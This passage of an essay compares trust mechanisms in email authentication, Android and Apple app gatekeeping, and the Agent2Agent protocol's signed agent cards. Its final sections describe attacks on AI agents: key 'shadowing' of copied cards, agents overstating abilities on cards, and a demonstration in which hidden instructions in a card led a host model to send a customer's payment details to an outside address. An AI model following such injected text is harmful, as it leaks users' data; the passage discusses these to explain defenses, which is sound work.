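| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfield's server sends it directly | Passes for Norfield | Passes for Norfield | Pass |
| A fraudster sends it | Passes for the fraudster's domain | Passes for the fraudster's domain | Fail |
| A forwarding address relays it unchanged | Fails | Passes for Norfield | Pass |
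| A mailing list adds a footer and reposts it | Passes for the list's domain | Norfield's signature fails | Fail |

A pass means that the owner of norfield.example authorised this use of the name. As Herr and Levine point out, it implies nothing about the merits of the message or of the domain's owner. It also does not cover the part of the address before the @ sign, so the workshop has to rely on Norfield to stop an apprentice from writing as "accounts".

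### Refusing by degrees

Browser makers decide when to refuse a web certificate, whereas DMARC starts with a policy published by the company whose domain a fraudster might use. Norfield's policy covers mail that uses its domain and fails the check. Norfield can choose "none" to express no preference, "quarantine" to ask mail providers to treat the mail as suspicious, which usually means sending it to the spam folder, or "reject" to ask them to refuse it. Providers can ignore the policy.

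If Norfield started at "reject", it would probably lose some of its own mail. Its invoicing service, for example, may send from servers that Norfield never listed. At "none", providers deliver mail as before but send Norfield regular reports on which servers used its name and whether their messages passed. Norfield can then fix the invoicing service's setup before asking providers to refuse mail. For companies whose staff send ordinary mail, Herr and Levine prescribe at least a month at "none" and then an equally long period at "quarantine" before moving to "reject".

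An earlier version of the standard also let owners apply a policy to a chosen percentage of their failing mail. According to EasyDMARC's *Forget DMARCbis. It's just DMARC Now*, this setting was removed because providers calculated the percentage differently and some owners who had set it to 10% never raised it. The revision, which *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) dates to 20 May 2026, instead has a test setting that lets owners ask providers to act one step more leniently than the published policy.

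For years, few domain owners took even the first step of publishing authentication records. SPF appeared as an experimental standard in 2006 and DMARC as a published specification in 2015, according to *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023). Two years later, *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) put DMARC adoption at 4.6%. Of 35 mail providers that *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) examined, 16 checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and four checked none of them. Domain owners and mail providers each gained little from adopting the protocols while few on the other side had done so. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* concluded that adoption would need an outside incentive, and named large mail providers as candidates to supply it.

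### The bulk-sender rules

In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication on all incoming mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. It also announced stricter rules, which Yahoo joined in adopting, for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in a day. From February 2024, these bulk senders had to pass both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the From line, and publish a DMARC record. They also had to offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail and keep spam reports from recipients below 0.3% of messages.

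*Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced similar authentication rules for Microsoft's consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail, with the same threshold of 5,000. Microsoft had planned to put failing mail in the junk folder, but within a month it decided to reject that mail instead. It said it wanted to avoid confusion over why a message was in the junk folder, according to a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*.

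| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Gmail requires some authentication from every sender |
| February 2024 | Google returns temporary errors on a small share of failing bulk mail |
| April 2024 | Google begins to reject failing bulk mail, gradually |
| May 2025 | Microsoft's rules take effect |
| November 2025 | Google steps up temporary and permanent rejections |

The temporary errors were a clever stage because a mail server that receives one normally tries again later, so the message is delayed rather than lost, and the error code identifies what the operator needs to fix. HKCERT's *google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* quotes Google's advice that senders use this period to fix their systems. A marketplace for agents could similarly have a period of some months in which it delays unsigned agents and states why, before it excludes them.

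Enforcement in 2026 is still incomplete. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that mail may be rejected or sent to spam when authentication fails or does not align, but a bulk sender with no DMARC record mainly faces slower delivery and loss of support. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes outright rejection, but a notice that Microsoft still displayed in March 2026 said that failing mail would go to the junk folder and that rejection would follow "shortly". Some mail is certainly being rejected, since an answer on Microsoft's help forum explains the rejection of a message that passed SPF and DMARC but failed DKIM. The DMARC standard would have accepted that message because it requires only an aligned pass from either SPF or DKIM.

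None of these providers requires bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy stricter than "none". Microsoft, replying to readers of its *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, said it wanted to tighten authentication over time without major disruption. It also exempted mail to its business customers, because their complicated mail routing can break DMARC. Google's rules likewise cover only personal Gmail accounts.

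As a result, many organisations have a DMARC policy of "none", which does not request the refusal of mail that fails authentication. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) checked 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 29% had no DMARC record and another 31% had a policy of "none". A provider that required an enforced policy today would refuse mail from most of them. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) found misconfigured email authentication at 766 of the 915 organisations that Chile classes as operators of vital importance, often with a policy of "none".

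### What fell in 2024

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's own figures on the 2024 rules, as reported by Forbes: 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. If the first two figures cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages remained. Yahoo and Microsoft do not appear to have published comparable numbers.

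These figures count unauthenticated messages, not harmful ones. The total falls when an honest newsletter starts signing, when a spammer gives up, and when a spammer starts signing, but only a spammer giving up directly makes anyone safer. Wen (2024), a Google product director, reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail users had flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credited new security features, chiefly AI filters, and did not mention authentication.

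Authentication probably helped the filters, though. Herr and Levine say that when a message passes DMARC, a provider can add it to the record of the domain in the From line. When a forgery fails, the provider can leave that record alone. Without authentication, a fraudster could use Norfield's good reputation and leave Norfield with the complaints.

### Signed spam, lookalike names and replay

Spammers can publish the same authentication records as anyone else. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) compared clean and phishing mail in a collection of billions of messages and found that 10.4% of the phishing messages and fewer than half of the clean ones passed DMARC in January 2020. The proportions stayed much the same for the next year, and authentication results were the least useful of all the features for telling the two kinds of mail apart.

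Suppose that exactly half of the legitimate messages in that mail passed DMARC and that one message in 100 was phishing. Out of 1,000 messages, a provider that refused everything without a DMARC pass would have stopped nine of the ten phishing messages and 495 of the 990 legitimate ones, or 55 legitimate messages for each phishing message. Refusal would block a smaller share of legitimate mail now, because the bulk-sender rules have pushed many legitimate senders to sign, but those rules also gave phishers a reason to sign.

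*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined why mail servers rejected spam sent through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that spammers use to hide where their mail comes from. Content filters accounted for 69.49% of the failed deliveries, blocklists of internet addresses for 30.19%, and authentication for 0.31%, so providers were stopping this spam almost entirely by other means than authentication. The 0.31% figure understates what authentication could catch, because servers often closed the connection before they had received a message to check.

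DMARC does not catch lookalike names. A fraudster who registers norfie1d.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can sign every message correctly and pass DMARC with a policy of "reject". A fraudster can also pass by writing from an ordinary webmail account with the display name set to "Norfield Components". Herr and Levine place both tricks outside DMARC's scope. Valid certificates on phishing sites pose the same problem. A purchasing agent could reliably catch the substituted digit only if it already had Norfield's domain on file.

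DKIM replay is a harder case because the signature does come from the domain it names. A spammer opens an account with a reputable mail provider and sends one message, which the provider signs, to another mailbox they control. The spammer then uses other servers to send unchanged copies to a million strangers. As *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* explains, DKIM signs parts of the message and does not depend on which servers carry it. The signature also does not cover the envelope, which names the actual recipient. The signature therefore still verifies and aligns with the provider's domain in the From line, so every copy passes DMARC.

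Signing the recipient's address too is the obvious fix for replay, but it would break honest forwarding, which also delivers a signed message to an address its author never chose. Requiring alignment on both SPF and DKIM, which Google expects to do eventually, would make replayed messages fail because they come from servers that the signing domain never listed. Forwarded messages fail for the same reason, so Google currently exempts them from its alignment rule.

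Agents that are online at the same time can avoid much of this difficulty by signing details specific to each request. Email cannot easily do this because it was designed for delivery through a series of relays. If Norfield's agent instead signs a general offer with no named buyer and no expiry, anyone can pass that offer on, and the signature will remain valid.

### Yahoo and the mailing lists

Banks and other companies that send mail only to their own customers can publish a policy of "reject" with little risk. Yahoo published one for yahoo.com in April 2014, after spammers forged its users' addresses. But Yahoo's users were ordinary people, many of whom posted to mailing lists.

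A typical list server receives a member's message, adds a footer or a subject tag, and sends it to everyone else. If the sender uses Yahoo, the change invalidates Yahoo's signature, and SPF then passes only for the list's domain. Providers that honoured Yahoo's policy therefore refused the copies. List software often treats repeated refusals as a sign that a mailbox no longer exists, so it could unsubscribe members because their providers had refused messages from Yahoo users.

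In the working group that revised DMARC, laura (2023), in *Dmarcbis way forward*, objected that such policies harm "uninvolved third parties" and preferred to ban them outright for domains whose users post to lists, but would accept softer wording. Jim (2024), in *Discussion Thread for Issue 155*, thought the problem went beyond lists. Jim's university alumni address broke the DKIM signatures on mail it forwarded, and senders could not know in advance that a recipient used such an address. On that view, hardly any domain can safely publish "reject".

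List operators adapted by replacing the author's address with one at the list's own domain, which passes DMARC. A message from bob@example.com might arrive from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Members get their mail again, but the check now covers the list instead of the person who wrote the message. Developers spent a decade on alternatives, but none has come into wide use. The best known, Authenticated Received Chain, lets an intermediary sign a record of the checks a message passed before the intermediary changed it.

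The 2026 standard says that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a "reject" policy, and it forbids providers to refuse a message solely because of that policy. Herr and Levine do not expect providers to comply, writing that few make allowances for forwarded mail and that "it is unlikely that any advice in this document will change that". A standards body can define when refusing mail is fair, but it cannot make Google or Microsoft adopt that definition.

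Agents will have intermediaries too. A comparison service that puts offers from suppliers' agents into a common format would invalidate the signatures on those offers, just as a mailing list invalidates an email's signature by adding a footer. A buyer's agent that refused everything without an intact signature would then reject offers from honest suppliers that had signed correctly.

### Small servers and the 5,000-message line

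A charity that runs its own mail server can publish every record correctly and still have large email providers refuse its mail, because they also score the internet address it comes from. The charity can't fix a bad score by signing its mail, since the score depends partly on other senders on the same network. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* records an error message that told senders to contact their internet service provider because part of the provider's network was on a blocklist. It also warns that spammers who route mail through a few home connections can badly damage the reputation of an otherwise clean provider.

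*Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) counts email among four earlier technologies that promised to act for their users. It finds that small independent senders face opaque barriers to delivery, while large operators hold the seats in the bodies that coordinate policy, such as the industry forum M3AAWG. People's inboxes improved a great deal over the same years, but according to the paper, the organised ability to challenge how providers filter mail collapsed, and satisfied users had little reason to notice.

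The large providers can answer that their rules are public and that the strictest apply only to senders of 5,000 messages a day. This is a fair answer on authentication, at least. Publishing the necessary records is free, senders can identify the fault from the error codes, and Mailgun, which sells email services, says many low-volume senders had little to change.

However, the threshold exempts fewer senders than it seems to. Google's *Email sender guidelines* have set some requirements for senders of any volume since 1 February 2024. Google adds up the mail from all of a domain's subdomains, and a sender that comes close to 5,000 messages in a single day counts as a bulk sender permanently, so one large appeal could put the charity in that class. Yahoo's Marcel Becker, cited by Mailgun, thinks any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender, whatever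 the number. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders were not familiar with the new requirements at all.

Small senders may also have nowhere to appeal. Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet every requirement, which on a plain reading excludes a charity that sends 200 messages a week. Providers do make mistakes. In March 2026 Microsoft was investigating a fault that might cause it to reject mail from certain addresses at higher rates. In the comments on Microsoft's 2025 announcement, one business said its mail was bouncing although SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Another commenter blamed the new rules for the loss of a verification link sent to a forwarding address more than 20 years old. These complaints show that some people were having trouble, but not how many honest small senders the providers turn away, which only the providers can count.

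The volume threshold may even increase the providers' reliance on reputation. A spammer with 100 domains can send 4,000 messages a day from each and never become a bulk sender, which is a Sybil attack on the threshold. Because domains are cheap, a provider that applies looser rules to small senders needs some other way to tell the charity from one of the spammer's domains. The obvious signals are the age and past behaviour of the sender's internet address, but a new server has no such history, even if it is honest.

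## App stores: review, developer identity and control of the gate

Google's new rules for Android apps will reach further than its rules for bulk email, which govern mail sent to Gmail users, because they will cover apps from stores and websites that Google does not run. During 2027, most Android phones will stop installing an app in the ordinary way unless its developer has registered their identity with Google. The company says this will stop fraudsters from returning under new names. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, has warned that it cannot survive the change in its present form. Apple has controlled iPhone apps more tightly and for longer, and its disputes with developers and regulators show what else a company can do when every app must pass its check.

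### What a developer has to prove

Suppose Norfield Components gives mechanics a parts catalogue app, which they download from its website. Installing an app without going through the phone's built-in store is called sideloading. The app has a package name, such as com.norfield.parts, and Norfield signs every version with a private key. A phone that already has the app will reject an update signed with a different key. Until now, Norfield could distribute the app this way without anyone having to know who owned the key.

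To register, Norfield must verify its identity and pay $25, according to Google's *Understanding Android developer verification*. It must also list the app's package name and prove that it holds the signing key. Individuals need government identification, while organisations need a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier from the data company Dun & Bradstreet that can take up to 28 days to arrive. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app, and compares the process to an airport's identity check, which is separate from bag screening.

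Google aims to stop repeat offenders by tying each key to a known person or organization. At present, when Google takes down a harmful app, its author can quickly publish another under a new name. If each new name requires a new verified identity, a banned author will find it harder to return.

Google exempts apps that an organisation installs from its own store on phones it manages, because the organisation's IT staff have already vetted them. Students and hobbyists can open a free limited account with only an email address. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google has raised the number of devices these accounts can share apps with from 20 to 50. A fraudster could open such an account, and 50 victims may be enough to make the fraud worthwhile if each loses their savings. But someone has to authorise each device, which should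 make strangers harder to reach.

### From four countries to every source

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Registration opens to all developers |
| August 2026 | Limited accounts launch |
| 30 September 2026 | Checks begin at seven app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand |
| January 2027 | Checks at the same seven stores begin to reach all other countries |
| Following months | Checks extend to every source of apps |

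Google chose the first four countries because they were particularly concerned about app scams. In March it planned to cover every app there from the start, but by June it had limited the first stage to apps from Google Play and the stores run by Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. In early December 2026, the requirement covers an app from Samsung's store in Brazil but not yet one from Norfield's website, so it has had little effect so far on fraudsters who rely on sideloading.

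Google's developer verification rule applies only to certified Android devices, which come with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites F-Droid's figure that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. The LineageOS project, whose version of Android leaves out those services, expects no effect on its users unless they add Google's software.

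Google says registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. As with Chrome's warnings, it has waited until nearly everything could pass before refusing the rest. But popular apps dominate a count of installs, so the remaining 1% could include many small ones. In June, Google (2026) said registered apps made up nearly all installs from Google Play but only "a large majority" of installs from elsewhere.

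### A day's wait for unregistered apps

Phone owners will still be able to install unregistered apps, either from a computer with a developer's tool called Android Debug Bridge or through what Google calls the advanced flow. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) lists the steps in the advanced flow. The owner opens the phone's developer options, switches on a setting for unverified developers, unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. After restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours, the owner can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

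The delay is particularly useful against fraud in which a caller claims to be from the victim's bank, says that the account is in danger and talks the victim through installing a "security" app. Restarting the phone would end the call, and the victim then has a day to ring the real bank. An honest user waits a day once, rather than losing access to the app permanently. The workshop could protect itself similarly by having its purchasing agent hold the first payment to any new supplier overnight.

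Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, says the procedure is a deterrent and that almost nobody will complete it. It also points out that the procedure runs through Google Play Services, a background program that Google can update without changing the operating system, so Google could tighten or remove the option at any time. This worry is fair, but the campaign overstates its case when it says Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out".

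### Ninety times more malware

Google's main evidence comes from its *Android developer verification* (2026), which reports more than 90 times as much malware from sideloaded sources as on Google Play. It does not specify whether this figure compares numbers of malicious apps or their share of installs.

If the figure is a share, sideloading is clearly riskier. But it is weak evidence for checking identity, because Google Play also reviews apps before publishing them and removes bad ones afterwards. The figure compares apps that have been reviewed and whose developers have been identified with apps that may have skipped both checks, and Google now proposes to identify the developers in the second group. Fraudsters who expect Google Play to reject their apps also go elsewhere, which widens the gap.

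A better test would compare malware from registered and unregistered developers who distribute apps through the same sources, or track fraud in the first four countries and in similar countries where the rule took effect later. The staged rollout could have allowed the second comparison, but its first stage leaves out the sideloaded apps that most worry Google.

Even a 90-fold difference can leave nearly all sideloaded apps harmless. For illustration, if one install in 100,000 from Google Play were malicious, and 90 in 100,000 from other sources, 99.91% of sideloaded installs would be safe. At that rate, an app worth £5 to its user would not be worth the risk if a malicious one would cost more than about £5,550, and malware that empties a bank account can easily cost that much. Caution about sideloaded apps can therefore be reasonable even when almost all of them are harmless. Registration,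 like any credential, helps only if it is harder for dishonest developers to get than for honest ones. Keep Android Open argues that the reverse is true, because malware authors can register while independent developers and dissidents often can't.

### F-Droid's objections

Unlike Google, F-Droid works from an app's published source code and regards the developer's real identity as irrelevant. Many of its apps come from volunteers, and under the new rule somebody has to register each package name with Google. heise online's *F-Droid* reports that the project says it cannot take over the identity of other people's apps or force contributors to register, and that the rule therefore "will end the F-Droid project" as it exists today. According to TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree*, F-Droid also expects to be unable to send updates, which would leave people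 with old versions of their apps. It doesn't know how many people this would affect because it has no user accounts.

Google first replied in autumn 2025 that sideloading was "fundamental to Android" and would continue. Android Authority's *Google insists sideloading on Android will survive* (2025) noted that this did not address the problem F-Droid had raised. Google has since published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores and built a tool that lets a store register apps on a developer's behalf. These save volunteers some work, but the developer still has to agree and have an account with Google. In September 2026, F-Droid announced its biggest update in a decade, as reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026). Whether F-Droid's warning was right will not be clear until the rule applies to apps from every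 source.

The objection about anonymity is harder to answer. Someone who writes a tool for protesters may have good reason not to give a company their name. Google replies that it will handle the information under its privacy policy, and that its legal process for answering government requests will not change. But a government cannot now get a developer's identity from Google if the developer has never registered. Once developers have to register, a government could request their identities, and the same legal process might well require Google to provide them. The limited account avoids the identity check, but it allows installation on only 50 phones, which is too few for a protest tool to be much use.

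The complaint about cost seems the weakest. Google says the $25 fee covers administration and that registering an app takes less than ten minutes. The fee could still stop someone abroad who has no way to pay it, and Google says it is working on more forms of payment.

More than 40 organisations, including Proton, the Tor Project and F-Droid, signed an open letter against the rule in February 2026. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* quotes the letter's complaint that Google is extending its authority into channels where it has "no legitimate operational role". The EFF, an American digital rights group that also signed, connects the rule to a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. When Google announced registration, it was fighting a court order in that case to stop punishing developers who use competing stores. The EFF thinks registration could give Google a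 new way to protect its own store.

No public evidence settles Google's motive. *LineageOS and Android's upcoming developer verification* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes the LineageOS developers' view that the two accounts can both be true: fraud is a real problem, and control over developers is a convenient side effect of solving it this way. For anyone who depends on the gate, what Google could later do with it matters more than the motive.

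### Apple checks the app as well

Apple requires developers to verify their identity and pay $99 a year, and its staff and software review every app and update before it enters the App Store. Ordinary iPhone owners have no other source of apps, except in a few places where the law has forced a change.

In February 2024 the password manager LastPass warned its customers about "LassPass", an app that had copied LastPass's branding and passed Apple's review. A fake password manager is especially dangerous because people type all their passwords into it. Apple removed the app after the warning. An identity check might not have prevented this, because the developer may have been who they claimed to be, like the owner of the Kentucky company called Stripe. The reviewers needed to notice that the app imitated one from another developer, which Apple's rules forbid.

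Apple reported that it reviewed more than 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected over 1.9 million, or about one in four. That total is a poor measure of how much harm review prevented, because it includes apps that crashed or broke a business rule, and one app can be rejected several times before it passes. A more useful figure is the roughly 320,000 rejected submissions that copied other apps, were spam or otherwise misled users. Apple did not count the bad apps that its reviewers approved, and outsiders cannot easily count them.

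Apple also closed more than 146,000 developer accounts that year over fraud concerns, all belonging to developers who had already passed enrolment. It rejected another 139,000 applicants at enrolment, so the process does stop some fraudsters, but the figures suggest that a determined one can often get past an identity check. Google's registration may face the same problem, and it doesn't include an app review that could catch fraudsters who pass the identity check.

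A company that can block malware from its app store can also block lawful apps. Apple approved ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, in 2025 and removed it that October. US Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal and that the app put officers at risk. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, called it protected speech. Officials were able to end new downloads with a request to Apple, without winning a court case against Aaron.

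### From safety review to commission

Apple takes a standard commission of 30% on digital goods sold in apps, or 15% from most small developers. For years it banned apps from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay elsewhere. Apple enforced the ban through the same review it uses to find malware, so its reviewers could reject an app for a payment link as well as for a hidden function. A developer who thought the commission was too high had no other way to reach iPhone users.

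Epic put its own payment system into Fortnite in August 2020, and Apple removed the game. Epic sued and lost most of its claims, but in September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let developers link to outside payment pages. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27% on the resulting sales. It also showed customers a full-screen warning that it was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases made on the web. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt, found that it had designed the warning to put people off, and barred it from charging any commission on such sales. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a complete ban on commission went too far, and it sent the question of a fair fee back to the lower court.

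The warning in that case resembled a browser's warning about an insecure site. But Apple lost money whenever a customer clicked through, and customers could not tell whether it was protecting them or its commission. Google takes no share of a website's sales when Chrome accepts the site's certificate, so its certificate warnings raise much less suspicion.

European law has tried to separate safety from commerce. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which limits what the largest platforms may do, Apple has had to allow competing app stores on iPhones since March 2024. Apple still checks apps from those stores for malware and confirms that they work as described, a process it calls notarisation, but it does not apply the App Store's rules on content and payment. Apple also announced a fee of €0.50 for each yearly install above the first million, even for apps from competing stores,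 so developers who left its store did not necessarily escape its fees. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Apple appealed.

### One checker or several

Some of these harms would remain even if Google and Apple had competitors. If Android accepted developer identities verified by any of ten independent organisations, a dissident would still have to give one of them a name, and a volunteer would still have to fill in forms. Any identity check causes these harms, so only a route without an identity check removes them.

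Other harms come from having a single checker. If there were ten, a developer unfairly rejected by one could apply to another, and a government that wanted an app removed would have to persuade all ten. None could charge a high commission for long, because developers would leave. Aaron's problem was of this second kind, since his identity was already public but he had no other way to reach iPhone users.

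A platform can have many app stores while one company checks the developers or apps for all of them. Android has many stores, but from 2027 a developer whom Google refuses to register will lose the normal way to distribute apps through any of them. European iPhone owners can choose between stores, but Apple must notarise every app.

When there are several checkers, one careless checker can endanger people who have never heard of it, as the certificate authority DigiNotar did. If Android accepted ten issuers, fraudsters would register with the most lenient. Someone would have to supervise the issuers and remove bad ones, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. That supervisor would also be a gatekeeper, but it would not decide on each app, and it need not earn anything from what the apps sell.

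Like app stores, registries of agent tools must decide whether to check the publisher, the code or both. A marketplace operator that both verifies agents and takes a share of their sales will face the same temptation as Apple. Amazon has already excluded outside shopping agents from a store where it also sells its own goods. If the workshop's purchasing agent can accept credentials from several issuers, none of which profits from the sale of brake pads, Norfield can apply to another issuer when one rejects it.

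## Agent2Agent: signed agent cards and what the signature proves

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different organisations pass work to each other. Any company with a website can publish a description of its agent, called an agent card, and sign it with its own key. The company can do this without paying a fee or getting an issuer's approval, but nobody checks what the card says.

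Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0, which settled how to sign a card, dates from 12 March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Open use is still rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Companies may run many more agents that outsiders cannot see.

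### One request for brake pads

If the workshop's agent wants a quote from Norfield's agent, it first needs that agent's card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows it to get the card from a fixed place on Norfield's website, from a catalogue of agents, or from the workshop's own settings. There is no standard catalogue, so an operator that wants to use a catalogue has to choose whose to rely on.

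The card names the agent, describes its skills in ordinary language and lists the network addresses where it takes requests. It can also state how callers must authenticate. If Norfield requires a login token from a particular identity provider, the workshop's agent has to get one outside A2A and send it with every request, which a stranger may be unable to do. Norfield can instead leave its agent open to anyone, or publish a basic card for everybody and a fuller one for logged-in callers. It could then quote list prices to strangers and trade prices to known customers.

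The workshop's agent now sends its request. Norfield's agent can answer at once or open a task with an identifier and a status. If it needs to know which brakes the pads must fit, it marks the task as waiting for input, and the workshop's agent replies under the same identifier. Norfield's agent returns the finished quote as an "artifact", the protocol's term for what a task produces.

If the job needs someone's approval, Norfield's agent can mark the task as waiting for authorisation, and the workshop's agent can pass the question to its owner. That status does not itself authorise anything. Neither agent sees the other's model, tools or instructions, so the companies can cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but the workshop has no evidence of what Norfield's agent is running.

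### Signing and checking the card

Two programs can write the same card with the fields in a different order or with different spacing, and a signature made on one version would fail on the other. Norfield's software therefore puts the card in a standard, or canonical, form before signing it. It leaves out any existing signatures and most fields that hold only a default value, sorts the rest alphabetically and removes unnecessary spaces. A fragment of the card might start like this:

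```
{
  "name": "Norfield Sales",
  "description": "Sells brake pads",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] }
}
```

In canonical form it becomes:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"Sells brake pads","name":"Norfield Sales"}
```

The empty list of extensions has gone. The "streaming" setting stays because Norfield set it explicitly.

The software then writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key, and may also give a web address for the public key. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop, signs the result with Norfield's private key and attaches the header and signature to the card.

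To check the card, the workshop's agent sets the signature aside, gets the public key, puts the rest of the card in canonical form again, and uses the key to test the signature against that text.

Many of these steps are optional under the A2A Protocol specification:

| Step | Status in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Publish an agent card | Required |
| Encrypt connections in live use | Required |
| Check the server's web certificate | Recommended |
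| Sign the card | Optional |
| Give the public key's address in the header | Optional |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
| Keep a list of trusted keys | Optional |
| Reject expired or revoked keys when verifying | Required |

When the card comes straight from Norfield's website, the site's web certificate protects it from tampering in transit. The signature is more useful when the card comes from a catalogue or a stored copy. The signature does not cover the quote that the agent sends afterwards. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes signing each message as well, so that its contents can still be checked after several agents have passed it on.

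### Whose key is it?

The workshop's agent can take the public key from its operator's list of trusted keys or from the address in the card's header. But whoever wrote the card also wrote the header address. A fraudster can copy Norfield's card, change only the network address for requests, sign the copy with a new key and point the header to a site that publishes that key. If the agent takes the key from that site, the signature will verify. Ghumare reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks calls this "shadowing". Signatures prevent it only if the agent has a reliable record of which key is Norfield's.

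Email had the same weakness until DMARC required the signing domain to match the one in the From line. A2A's verification steps don't check that the key's address matches the provider named on the card, so an operator has to add that check. For example, the workshop could accept Norfield's key only from norfield.example. A valid signature would then show that whoever controls that domain published the card, which is about as much as a free web certificate shows.

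An attacker who breaks into Norfield's website could replace both the card and the published key. A client that had kept the old key would detect the change, but the change alone wouldn't show whether an attacker or Norfield had made it. The specification allows several signatures on one card, so Norfield can sign with both the old and new keys when it changes them. The client then has good reason to accept the new key, unless the attacker has also stolen the old one.

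### What to do with an unsigned card

The specification is ambiguous about unsigned cards. Its section on signing recommends that clients verify at least one signature "before trusting an Agent Card", which implies that they should not trust an unsigned one. Its section on the card's web location recommends only that clients verify signatures "when present". Neither passage requires a client to refuse an unsigned card.

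The decision therefore falls to whoever builds or runs the client. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verifying are separate options, and developers have to turn on each one, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A2A's own Python toolkit includes a verifier that raises an error if a card has no signature, but developers have to add it to the client. Ghumare puts verifying cards ahead of any other security work, because an unverified card is "a URL a stranger chose for you".

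For a simple quote, the workshop could reasonably accept an unsigned card fetched directly from Norfield's site. The web certificate has already confirmed the domain, and asking for a price risks little if the request contains nothing confidential. Refusal makes more sense when the card comes from somebody else's catalogue or the next step is a payment. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not report how many of their 310 cards were signed, so it is hard to say how many honest agents a stricter rule would turn away. Signing is free and takes a few lines of code, so most of those agents could comply if given some warning, as bulk email senders did.

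### A valid signature on a misleading card

A correctly signed card can still be false. Norfield could sign a promise of next-day delivery that it never keeps. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points out that nothing inherently ties a card to the program that answers requests, so the two may not match. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes an agent that exaggerates its abilities on its card to win tasks from other agents. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an agent can pass every identity check because it is lying only about its abilities.

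An agent card can also contain a prompt injection aimed at the client's model. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (March 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated hotel booking. A customer gave a host agent their name, travel dates and payment card details. The host had already collected agent cards from several other agents, and the description in one of them contained hidden instructions. The host's model followed them and sent the customer's details to an outside address. It then passed the booking to the hotel agent as usual, so the customer might not have noticed.

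The host gave its model every stored card before the model chose an agent, so a malicious agent could do harm without getting the booking. A host that wants to refuse unverified agents has to do so before their cards reach the model.

Keysight sells security-testing software that includes the attack. It did not report how often the attack succeeded, and it did not test signed cards. But a signature would not have stopped the attack if the attacker had signed the card, because the attacker was its author. It would have shown afterwards which key signed the card, which helps if someone can trace the key to a company.

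Keysight blames designs that put agent cards into the model's context without strictly separating them from instructions. The host in its demonstration could also send data to any address and run code. If ordinary software had restricted the host to sending booking details to the chosen hotel agent's listed address, the theft would have failed even though the text had misled the model.

### Screening what the card says

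Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose screening each card before another agent reads it and decides whether to hire the card's owner. The screen first checks that the card has the required fields, then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs such as invisible characters or suspicious web addresses. Finally, a separate language model judges the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it cannot make it send anything.

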